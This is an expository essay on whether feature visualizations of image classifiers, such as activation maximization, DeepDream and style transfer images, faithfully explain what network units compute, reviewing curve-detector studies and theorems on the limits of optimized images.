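# Do Feature Visualizations Show What a Neural Network Computes? Activation Maximization, DeepDream and Style Transfer as Explanations

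## The three kinds of image, and what it would mean for one to be faithful

Feature visualization is a family of techniques for making pictures that show what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to. A researcher picks a quantity inside the network, such as how strongly one part reacts, and a computer adjusts an image in small steps to increase that quantity. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced the idea in 2009. It became widely known in the summer of 2015, when Google engineers released DeepDream, a program that fills photographs with dogs, birds and towers, and a group in Tübingen published neural style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a chosen painting.

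The people who developed these techniques offered the pictures as explanations as well as art, and researchers still use them to study networks, though whether they should is disputed. A picture full of dog faces, made by increasing the response of one part of a network, may be a good record of what that part does, or it may only look like one.

### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, represented as a list of numbers, and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as banana, Irish setter and dumbbell. Researchers have done most of this work on InceptionV1, a 2014 Google classifier also called GoogLeNet. It takes colour images 224 pixels on a side, so its input is about 150,000 brightness values.

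A stack of layers connects the input to the scores. Such networks typically have 10 to 30 layers, according to *Inceptionism*, the Google blog post that presented DeepDream (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). Each layer contains many neurons. A neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is called the neuron's activation.

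Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. The neurons that share a filter make up a channel. Their activations form a rough map of the image, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. "Unit" means whichever part of the network someone is studying, usually a single neuron or a channel.

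Training determines what each unit responds to, and nobody decides it in advance. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. During training, a program compares the network's scores with the correct labels and computes a gradient, which lists how fast the error would change if each weight moved a little. The program then moves every weight a small step to lower the error, and repeats. By the end, the early layers usually respond to edges and corners, the middle layers to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last layers to whole objects.

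Feature visualization uses the same calculus on a different set of numbers. It holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. Consider a toy neuron that looks at two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂, and has the activation

a = 2x₁ − x₂

Training would use the slopes of the activation with respect to the weights, x₁ and x₂, to change the neuron. Activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the pixels, 2 and −1, to change the picture. Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second raises the activation. In a deep network the slopes depend on the current picture, so the computer has to recalculate them after every step. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which gave the method its best-known form, used 2,560 steps for most of its images.

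### What each kind of image optimizes

An *optimized image* is made by activation maximization, which usually starts with random noise and changes it to raise one unit's activation. The unit can be anywhere in the network, including the final layer, where a unit's output is the score for a class. Mordvintsev and colleagues made a picture of bananas by raising the banana score, but this worked well only after they added a constraint, called a prior, that the picture should have the statistics of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels.

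*DeepDream* typically starts from a photograph and changes it to increase the activation of a whole layer. No one chooses what will appear in the image. The procedure amplifies whatever the layer already responds to in the photograph, so a cloud that faintly resembles a bird turns into a detailed bird over many steps.

*Neural style transfer* matches a new image to two given pictures. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) start from noise and use, for example, a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen and Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The new image has to reproduce the photograph's activations in one fairly deep layer, which fixes its content, and the painting's channel correlations in several layers, which fixes its style. The correlations come from the Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places, summed over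 the whole image. The sum discards position, so the painting's brushwork carries over but its village and cypress do not.

All three differ from saliency maps, a more familiar tool that also uses gradients with respect to the input. A saliency map marks the pixels in a given photograph that most affect the network's score for it. Simonyan and colleagues presented saliency maps and class images in the same paper, and they describe the class images as "not specific to any particular image". A saliency map only has to be accurate about one input, whereas people usually take an optimized image to show how a unit behaves in general.

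### Faithful and plausible

Two terms from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) are useful for describing the dispute. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper is about programs that process language, but the distinction applies to other models too. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. For example, if someone trains a second program to imitate explanations that people have written, its output will sound right but may have no connection to what the original model did.

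Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because people act on it. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that helps its users without being faithful. It explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of a text. When the answer is correct it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong it highlights random punctuation. Users would soon do better at their task, since they would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. An explanation's usefulness therefore doesn't prove that it is faithful, and neither does people's approval of it.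 They argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation.

Pictures are especially prone to this problem. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a vivid graphic can give people a strong sense of understanding whether or not it is accurate. An essay on the website of Explainable Intelligent Systems adds that researchers repeatedly adjusted the feature visualization procedure and kept the changes that made the pictures easier for people to make out, so we shouldn't infer from intelligible pictures that the network is intelligible. The pictures may still be accurate, but their legibility alone is poor evidence of that, because the tuning might have produced it either way.

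People can still take part in a fair test. In *forward simulation*, which Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts what the model will do. Researchers then check the prediction against the model's actual output, without asking whether the explanation looked good.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies, so it will always misrepresent the model on some inputs, and a critic can always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and regions of the input space. An optimized image could be a good guide to the photographs that excite a unit most but a poor one to how it responds to other photographs.

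### Four claims about one picture

Suppose a researcher picks a channel in the middle of InceptionV1, optimizes an image from noise to activate it, and gets a picture crowded with eyes, noses and fur in arrangements not found on any real dog. The researcher labels the channel a dog face unit. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a similar InceptionV1 unit that they believe detects dog heads in any pose. A researcher who publishes such a picture may be making any of four claims with it.

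The most modest claim, the *excitation* claim, is that the picture excites the unit. We can settle this by running the picture through the network once and comparing the unit's activation with those that ordinary photographs produce. The dispute is over the three further claims that people make.

The *reading* claim is that what a person sees in the picture is what excites the unit. A person may see dog faces when the unit is responding to the fur, or to an adversarial pattern, a fine texture spread over the picture that strongly changes the network's output but means nothing to people. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation or because the prior favoured it, but a viewer can't tell which parts raised the activation. *Feature Visualization* gives a real example, an InceptionV1 unit whose image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the researchers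 generated several different images that all excited the unit, some had no eyes, so the researchers revised their reading to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported the new reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The example gives some support to both sides, because the first reading was wrong but was corrected using more generated images and real photographs.

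Suppose that the reading is right and dog faces do drive the unit. The *prediction* claim is that the picture shows enough to predict the unit's response to ordinary inputs, such as a wolf, a dog from behind, a cat or the front of a car. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) takes "understanding" a unit to mean being able to predict its activation, f(x), for an input x that one has not seen before. It distinguishes three standards: an exact prediction, a prediction within some margin of error, and a prediction only of whether f(x) is closer to the unit's maximum or to its minimum. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adopts the similar principle that a language model's explanation of its own answer should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

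A correct reading can fail this test because a picture of what excites a unit leaves out what inhibits it. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier whose score for "Irish setter" rises when the snouts of other breeds are absent. An image that maximizes the setter score will contain as little of those snouts as possible, so a viewer can't learn from it that they matter. Likewise, the imagined dog face unit might shut off whenever a cat's ear appears, and its picture would not show this.

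The *mechanism* claim goes further still, holding that the network processes ordinary inputs in the way the picture suggests. A viewer who sees eyes, noses and fur in the picture concludes that earlier units for those features feed the dog face unit when the network processes a photograph of a dog. That could be false even if every prediction were correct. Two units might give identical activations on every photograph in a collection, one by combining facial parts and the other by responding to some texture that happens to occur only on dogs' faces. The optimized picture might also activate the unit through one set of earlier units while photographs of real dogs activate it through another.

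Theorists of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal parts, have recently named this distinction. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates behavioural faithfulness, in which the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, in which the intermediate steps match as well. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the explanatory kind by comparing the intermediate activations that an explanation implies with the model's own, over a stated distribution of inputs. A picture has no intermediate activations to compare, so the standard applies to the explanation that a researcher gives using the picture. An image that began as noise is also not a sample of ordinary photographs, so a researcher needs a further argument to infer how the network processes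 photographs from how it processes that image.

Other researchers have divided the question slightly differently. In *Curve Detectors*, a study of InceptionV1 units that respond to curved lines, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) separate three claims: that curves cause the units to fire, that many kinds of curve do so, and that nothing else does. Leavitt and Morcos list three assumptions that such pictures encourage: that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron has a clearly defined job, and that the neuron's behaviour represents the network's. The last assumption concerns the whole network, and an image could satisfy all four claims about the dog face unit and still reveal very little about how InceptionV1 tells a setter from a spaniel.

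For DeepDream, the same claims apply to a layer instead of a unit. For style transfer, the counterpart of excitation is a close numerical match to the two target pictures, which again takes one run to check. Gatys and colleagues make a much stronger claim, about mechanism, when they present their results as an account of how a network can represent content and style independently.

Someone can easily defend one of these claims and be attacked on another. *Feature Visualization* recommends optimization because it separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely accompany them. That argument supports a reading, whereas Geirhos and colleagues set out to test prediction and mechanism. Someone could accept that dog faces excite the unit, and that the picture was the quickest way to find this out, without being able to predict how the unit will respond to the next photograph.

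## The case that optimized images show what a unit responds to

Activation maximization began as a way to look at layers that researchers could not inspect directly. A neuron in the first layer has one weight for each pixel it looks at, so a researcher can print the weights as a small picture, and that picture also shows the input that excites the neuron most. Deeper neurons take their input from other neurons, so their weights make no such picture. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, considered searching the data for the inputs that excite a deep unit most. But they would have had to decide how many inputs to keep and how to combine them, and they could not easily tell which part of each input the unit was responding to. They saw no need to limit the search to inputs that already existed, and wrote it as an optimization problem:

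x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the input, h(x) is the unit's activation, and ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without a limit on length, the computer could often keep raising the activation just by increasing the contrast. For the toy neuron with activation a = 2x₁ − x₂, the input of length 1 that gives the highest activation is x₁ = 0.89, x₂ = −0.45. These are the neuron's weights, 2 and −1, scaled down to length 1.

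For a deep unit nobody can work out the answer with algebra, so the computer climbs towards it. It starts from random pixels and repeats the step

x ← x + η ∂h/∂x

where ∂h/∂x is the gradient with respect to the pixels and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After each step it rescales x to the permitted length. It stops when the activation no longer grows much.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on two early kinds of deep network, trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of nature photographs. They ran the search nine times for each unit, from different random starts. Most runs ended in roughly the same pattern with about the same activation, which surprised them because a deep unit's activation can have many separate peaks. They also fed each unit's pattern back into the network, recorded all the other units, and found that the pattern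 mostly excited the unit it came from. They concluded that the pattern gives "a good characterization of what the unit does".

That conclusion depended on the data. On 20-by-20-pixel patches, the runs no longer converged on one pattern, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked earlier only because the images were so simple. With inputs as large as InceptionV1's, the resulting image depends heavily on the search method.

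### What to maximize

*Feature Visualization* sets out several quantities that a researcher can maximize. Write a[i, j, c] for the activation of channel c at row i and column j of a layer. The main choices are then:

- one neuron: f(x) = a[i, j, c]
- one channel: f(x) = the sum of a[i, j, c] over all positions i, j
- one class: f(x) = sₖ, the network's raw score for class k, called a logit

Most of the images in the article come from the channel version, which rewards the pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. DeepDream's objective is the sum of all the squared activations in a layer.

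The class version uses the raw score because the obvious alternative, the probability, has a loophole. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose there are only two classes, banana and dumbbell, and both have a score of 2. The banana probability is 50%. If a change to the picture lowers the dumbbell score to −2, the banana probability rises to 98%, although the banana score has not changed. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximize raw scores for this reason. *Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking images from raw scores but presents the reason as less certain, since the softmax function may simply be harder to optimize through.

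### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

On InceptionV1, gradient ascent with no further constraint mostly fails. The activation rises, but the image fills with noise and fine repetitive patterns, called high-frequency because their brightness changes back and forth over a pixel or two. According to *Feature Visualization*, some of what the neuron detects tends to appear if the optimization runs long enough, but the fine patterns still dominate.

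Part of the cause is how these networks shrink an image as it passes through them. Some layers move their filter two pixels at a time instead of one (a stride of two). *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a two-by-two filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, moving over an image with a stride of two. Only one of the four weights applies to each pixel, so the slope of the summed output is −1 for the pixels under the last weight and 1 for all the others. A step that increases the output therefore adds a regular grid to the image. With a stride of one, all four weights would apply to every pixel away from the border, so every slope there would be 2 and no grid would form.

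Max pooling has a similar effect. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small block, so only that activation's position receives a gradient. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) measured the gradients of ResNet50, another image classifier, and found that their high-frequency content rose sharply at max-pooling layers. Gradients that had passed through average pooling had less high-frequency content.

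This explains how fine patterns get into the gradient. The patterns also raise the unit's activation, because image classifiers are very sensitive to small changes of this kind. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that researchers use much the same gradient ascent to make adversarial patterns that cause a network to misclassify a photograph. *Feature Visualization* calls the two kinds of pattern closely related but acknowledges that it cannot fully explain why the patterns form.

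An image full of these patterns easily passes the excitation test. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert still reject such images, because the patterns do not occur in the photographs the network normally handles, and they want to know how it works "in real life". That aim is sensible, but it changes what a published image can show, because the researchers maximized the unit while steering away from pictures they had already decided not to count.

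### The 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* stores the picture as the strengths of a set of waves that add up to it, from broad, gradual waves to fine ripples, instead of as pixel brightnesses. This Fourier representation can express any picture that pixels can. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger than the ripples, so the method rescales the waves to give them all equal energy. An optimization step of a given size then changes broad shapes a lot and ripples only a little.

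Colour gets similar treatment. The red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together, so the optimization uses three other colour coordinates, calculated from correlations measured in the training images, that don't.

In Zhu and Cangelosi's notation, each step of an optimization in Fourier space is

z ← z + η ∂f(τ(F⁻¹(z)))/∂z

where z holds the strengths of the waves, F⁻¹ turns them into pixels, and τ is a small random transformation that changes at every step. *Feature Visualization* takes its 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size separately for each coordinate, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program:

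- pads the picture with a border of 16 pixels
- shifts it by up to 16 pixels
- enlarges or shrinks it by up to 5%
- rotates it by up to 5 degrees
- shifts it again by up to 8 pixels
- crops the padding

The random transformations weaken any pattern that has to line up with the network's grid. In the example with the four weights, random shifts apply each weight to a given pixel equally often, so every pixel has the same average slope, 0.5, and the grid disappears. The network still detects a dog's ear after a shift of a few pixels, so the steps that draw it add up. The transformations change the objective to the unit's average activation over many slightly moved versions of the picture.

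Storing the picture as waves changes only the direction of the steepest step, not the objective. A picture produces the same activation however the computer stores it, so the peaks keep their heights and belong to the same pictures as before. Suppose that strengthening a broad wave by one unit would raise the activation by 1, and strengthening a ripple by one unit would raise it by 3. Gradient ascent then changes the ripple three times as much as the wave. If the computer instead measures the broad wave in units four times as large, one new unit raises the activation by 4, so gradient ascent moves the wave by 4 new units, or 16 old ones, for every 3 units of ripple. The picture now changes mainly in its broad shapes, although the network and the activation are the same.

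For an image of this size, the activation can have many peaks, and gradient ascent climbs whichever one its path leads to. A path that favours broad shapes can end on a different peak from one that favours ripples, even though both increase the activation at every step.

*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether this fully explains the improvement. The change of coordinates might only speed up the climb, so that ordinary gradient ascent would reach the same picture given enough steps. Ordinary gradient ascent was still improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which supports that idea. But the new coordinates reduced the fine patterns even with every other constraint switched off, which counts against it. Either way, the choice of coordinates affects what a viewer sees when the program stops.

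Other ways of removing the noise also have drawbacks. Blurring the image at each step, or penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, weakens real edges along with the noise. Priors learned from photographs give the most realistic images, but a viewer may be unable to tell what came from the prior and what from the unit.

Researchers still use versions of the 2017 recipe. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies one, using the Adam optimizer for 2,048 steps, to features that a sparse autoencoder found in a network that processes images of patients' neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large set. The objective for optimizing the images includes a penalty that encourages dark backgrounds, so a dark background in one of them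 is weak evidence about the feature.

### Causes and the things that accompany them

The main argument for optimizing images is that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause in the data. The photographs that activate a unit most are easier to interpret and can be found just by searching the dataset, but they can contain both.

Suppose the toy neuron's images have a third pixel, x₃, that doesn't affect the neuron's activation but is exactly as bright as x₁ in every photograph in the dataset. The photographs that activate the neuron most will tend to have a bright third pixel, so someone who looked only at them could easily conclude that the neuron responds to it. But the slope of the activation with respect to x₃ is zero, so activation maximization leaves x₃ unchanged and adjusts only the two pixels that affect the activation.

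*Curve Detectors* describes a unit in InceptionV1 that a researcher might take for a clock detector, because many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks. The optimized image shows a curve, which indicates that the unit responds to the clock's curved rim and not to the rest of the clock.

Olah and colleagues argue in *Zoom In* that optimization establishes a causal link, because "everything in the resulting image was added to cause the neuron to fire more". That would be exactly true only if optimization followed the unit's gradient alone. Any constraint that makes the image more natural can add content of its own. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) say in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that they avoided priors learned from photographs when checking what InceptionV1's neurons mean, so that the content of each image would stay causally linked to the neuron's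 firing. Lighter constraints can also add content. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that its diversity term, which pushes several images of one unit to differ, can introduce unrelated details such as eyes.

The best-known example of an optimized image revealing something unexpected is in the Google post *Inceptionism*. Mordvintsev and colleagues optimized images to maximize a classifier's score for "dumbbell", and the dumbbells in them had muscular arms attached. They concluded that the network had failed to learn the essence of a dumbbell, and suggested that its training images might never have shown one without an arm holding it.

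The arms are compatible with the argument, even though optimization was supposed to leave out things that merely accompany dumbbells. The argument concerns what causes the network to respond, which can differ from what makes an object a dumbbell. If nearly all the training photographs contained arms, the network could have learned to treat them as evidence of a dumbbell. In the toy example, training would then have given x₃ a positive weight, and activation maximization would correctly brighten it. Photographs alone could not have shown whether the network used the arms, because the highest-scoring ones would probably contain arms either way.

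On this reading, which I think is the more likely one, the dumbbell images are a success for the method. The post's prior concerns properties such as the correlation of neighbouring pixels, and it is hard to see how that could produce an arm. But the post reports no independent check, such as comparing the scores of dumbbell photographs with and without arms, or testing whether adding arms to other pictures raises their dumbbell score. The images also don't show how much the arms matter. The method adds whatever raises the score, so arms could appear even if a dumbbell alone scored nearly as well.

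Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a check of this kind in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They collected activations from a million photographs, averaged similar ones, and made an optimized image for each average. When they compared the images associated with InceptionV1's "grey whale" and "great white shark" labels, one of the shark images resembled the red stitching on a baseball. They thought it showed a detector that responds both to stitching and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should make the network more likely to label it a shark. When they pasted in a small baseball, the top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

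The researchers then tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs per class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about 40% of the photographs, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to make sure that the label wasn't changing just because the patch covered the original object.

This is better evidence than the dumbbells, because the researchers used the images to make a prediction about photographs, and the prediction could have failed. But they picked the examples by hand, tested one network, and say that many comparisons yield no working patch. Their atlas also labels each image with the classes it supports, and "baseball" was the top label for this one, so the prediction did not come from the picture alone. The test relied on experts who knew the network well. Later experiments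 with volunteers tested whether other people can identify causes from optimized images.

### Curve detectors

*Feature Visualization*, which presented the 2017 recipe, concludes that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and recommends combining it with other tools. The recipe's developers and their colleagues combined methods most thoroughly for the curve detectors, a family of ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at its own preferred orientation. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments for this description, and *Curve Detectors* reports many of the experiments.

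The first evidence is that maximizing these units always produces images of curves, even with the diversity term. But *Curve Detectors* questions how much this shows, because an optimized image is a superstimulus, meaning that it excites the unit more than ordinary inputs do. The unit might behave quite differently at lower activations, or respond weakly to something else that maximization never reveals.

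Optimized images can produce much stronger responses than ordinary ones. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimized image activated the face area in a model of brain responses about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. The paper cautions that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 ordinary images by hand, without seeing the activations, to learn how unit 379, one of the curve units, responds to them. The images came from every level of activation, and he sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and unrelated images. When the unit fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve.

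However, the unit fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images labelled as curves made it fire weakly or not at all. The researchers therefore weighted activations by size as well as frequency to estimate how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's total output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output.

They regard this as consistent with a curve detector and attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. As evidence, they show pictures of what drove the unit in particular photographs, and these reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But they made those pictures by feature visualization too, applied to the earlier units that had contributed to the response, so someone who doubts optimized images has little reason to accept the pictures as a correction to the hand labels.

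Drawings provide a more independent test. The researchers drew curves of many orientations and radii and measured the responses. The drawings that excited a unit most had about the same orientation and curvature as its optimized image, and they raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colour of a curve or filling it in made little difference, while straight lines and sharp corners produced much weaker responses. The researchers also rotated photographs that excited one unit. As its response faded, the unit for the next orientation began to fire.

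The drawings also showed that barely visible changes to a curve sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, which is why the paper calls the units fragile. So knowing that a unit detects curves lets a person predict roughly which inputs will activate it, but the prediction for a particular input may be quite wrong.

The remaining arguments come from the network's weights. Each curve detector takes much of its input from cruder curve detectors in the previous layer, through a 5×5 grid of weights. For an earlier detector with a similar orientation, the positive weights form an arc, so the later unit detects a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit the later unit. Units in the next layer combine the curve detectors' outputs to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata,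 Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand according to this account, and its units responded to drawn curves much as the original curve detectors do.

The drawings, the hand labels and the weights could each have contradicted the optimized images but broadly did not, which is strong evidence that the images correctly show what these units respond to. The weights also support a claim about mechanism that the images could not have established. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the units may have a second trigger but argue that it would have to be rare or weak.

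It is less clear how far the result extends to other units. The researchers chose curve detectors partly because curves are easy to draw and the units lie only a few layers from the input. *Zoom In* says that some of these checks take much more effort for a unit such as a dog head detector. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that InceptionV1's neurons seem unusually meaningful compared with those of other networks, for unknown reasons. Even in InceptionV1, some units respond to both cats and cars. The curve study also took months, although the team had expected a week.

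Nobody can repeat that for every unit, so in practice researchers rely on the optimized image and some photographs. *Curve Detectors* defends this shortcut. It describes the two together as strong evidence and says that a first glance was enough to understand the basics of the curve units. That first impression was right, but the ten units were carefully chosen, so we can't infer from them how often first impressions are right in general.

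Later work still interprets the ten units as curve detectors but has revised the account of how the network detects curves. The units leave gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network and found more curve features that fill several of these gaps, each spread over a combination of neurons. Gorton interpreted features using both optimized images and photographs from ten levels of activation, which guards against judging a feature only by its most extreme examples.

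In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, use a method that allows a single feature to span several dimensions of a layer's activations. One such feature stayed active for curves at every orientation. They conclude that the network represents orientation as one continuous quantity, and that each curve neuron responds to part of it. If they are right, the optimized images correctly showed that curves excite these neurons, but ten separate pictures of ten curves did not show that the neurons all depend on the same underlying representation.

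## The case that a strongest-activating image cannot explain a unit

The study of curve detectors took months because its researchers wanted to know how the units behave away from their maximum, which optimized images do not show. Geirhos and colleagues, in a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, conclude that without that extra work an optimized image explains little. They show mathematically that knowing where a function is largest barely limits its values anywhere else. They also found in an experiment that InceptionV1 processes the optimized image of a class very differently from photographs of that class.

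### What a highest point reveals about a function

Let f(x) be a unit's activation on an image x. On a real network, activation maximization usually finds only one of many peaks, but suppose it finds the highest. Suppose the researcher also searches for the image with the lowest activation and finds it. The researcher then knows two images and the unit's activation on each.

Take a neuron that looks at two pixels, with brightness a and b, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It might compute either of these functions:

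f(a, b) = 0.1a + 0.9b

g(a, b) = 0.9a + 0.1b

Both functions have their minimum, 0, when both pixels are black, and their maximum, 1, when both are white. The researcher would therefore get the same four facts from either neuron. If the first pixel is white and the second is black, the activation is 0.1 if the neuron computes f and 0.9 if it computes g, and the researcher cannot know which to expect. A guess of 0.5 will be wrong by 0.4 in both cases, and any other guess will be further off in one of them.

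The optimized image, two white pixels, correctly shows that each white pixel raises the activation of both neurons. But it does not show how much each pixel matters, just as the picture of dumbbells with arms did not show how much the dumbbells and the arms each mattered.

This example depends on how the search limits the pixels. Erhan and colleagues fixed the length of the input instead of the range of each pixel. With a length of 1, the best input for f is (0.11, 0.99) and the best input for g is (0.99, 0.11), so the two optimized images differ and reveal the neurons' weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that constraining the search could make functions this simple predictable. But a unit deep in a network is not a simple weighted sum of pixels, so its best input does not reveal its weights this way.

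### The theorems

The general results cover the three standards of prediction introduced earlier: predicting the activation exactly, predicting it within some margin, and predicting only whether it is closer to the unit's maximum or minimum.

Write Φ(f) for the four facts that a perfect search provides:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

Here x_min and x_max are the two images, and f_min and f_max are their activations. A decoder, D, is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction for every possible input. It could be a computer program or a person's judgement, and the theory allows it to be arbitrarily sophisticated.

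Some predictive ability comes free. According to Proposition 1, there is a decoder that satisfies the following for every function f and every input x:

|f(x) − D(Φ(f))(x)| ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

The decoder always guesses the midpoint of the unit's activation range. If the range is 0 to 10, a person who answers "5" every time will never be off by more than 5. This guess doesn't use the images, so if the images explain anything about the unit, someone who looks at them should be able to do better.

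Theorem 1 rules out any guarantee of doing better. Choose any decoder D and any function f, which may be a neural network. There is then another function f′ of the same kind for which Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and, for at least one input x,

|f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min) / 2

The proof needs only one pixel, with brightness x between 0 and 1, and two functions:

late(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

early(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

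The late function stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1. The early function rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both are lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1. But at x = 0.5 the late function is 0 and the early function is 1, so any single prediction for both functions at that input must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

Both functions are simple, since a single neuron can compute the late function and a pair of neurons can compute the early one. Each function has a flat stretch, so it reaches its minimum or maximum at many inputs. Giving the flat stretches a slight slope would remove these ties and leave the gap at x = 0.5 almost as wide. The two functions also differ at other inputs, by an average of 0.5 over the whole range.

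Theorem 2 deals with the easiest kind of prediction. Let m be the midpoint between f_min and f_max, and let **1**[…] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For any decoder and any function f that is not constant, there is again a function f′ of the same kind with Φ(f′) = Φ(f), and an input x for which

**1**[f′(x) > m] ≠ **1**[D(Φ(f′))(x) > m]

The decoder puts the activation on the wrong side of the midpoint. The same follows from the early and late functions, because at x = 0.5 one is at its maximum and the other is at its minimum. So even a perfect optimized image does not guarantee that a person can tell an input that excites the unit strongly from one that does not excite it at all.

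### What a user would have to know already

Geirhos and colleagues work out how much it would help a user to know something about the function before seeing any images. The table gives their results, from no prior knowledge to a great deal. "Yes" means the four facts are enough to guarantee the prediction for every input.

| What the user knows about the function | Exact value? | Value within any chosen margin? | Nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
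|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network that minimizes the average error on some set of data | No | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate L (Lipschitz) | No | No | Only if L is small |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant within each of several regions (piecewise affine) | No | No | No |
| Raising the inputs never lowers it, or never raises it (monotonic) | No | No | No |
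| It is straight or curves upwards everywhere (convex) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No | No |
| It is a multiple of a single input plus a constant (affine, one input) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It has the same value everywhere (constant) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The early and late functions cover most of the rows, since both are monotonic, piecewise affine and easy for a neural network to compute. Convexity helps a little, because the proof for convex functions guarantees an error of only a quarter of the range instead of half. That error still rules out predictions within an arbitrarily small margin.

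The Lipschitz row gives an example of knowledge that would help the user. Suppose a function of one pixel rises from 0 to 1 and the user knows that its slope never exceeds 1. The function must then be f(x) = x, so the user can predict every value. If the slope may be as high as 2, both the early and the late function are possible again. A bound on the slope therefore helps only if it is tight, but image classifiers are known for responding strongly to tiny changes in the image.

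The proof for affine functions wrongly treats a function of two inputs whose lowest point is (0, 0) as fully recoverable from the four facts. In the two-pixel example, f and g both have their lowest point there and still differ. The answers in the table are still correct, and if anything the images reveal less about affine functions than the appendix suggests.

### Worst cases and trained networks

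The theorems show that predictions from optimized images aren't guaranteed to be right, but not that they usually fail. Every decoder fails on some function, but the unit a researcher is studying may not compute that function. Geirhos and colleagues accept this and use it to explain why volunteers in earlier experiments could predict units' responses better than chance. On their account, the volunteers' way of reading the images happened to suit those units, and would fail on other units with identical images. A researcher cannot tell from the images alone which kind of unit they are studying.

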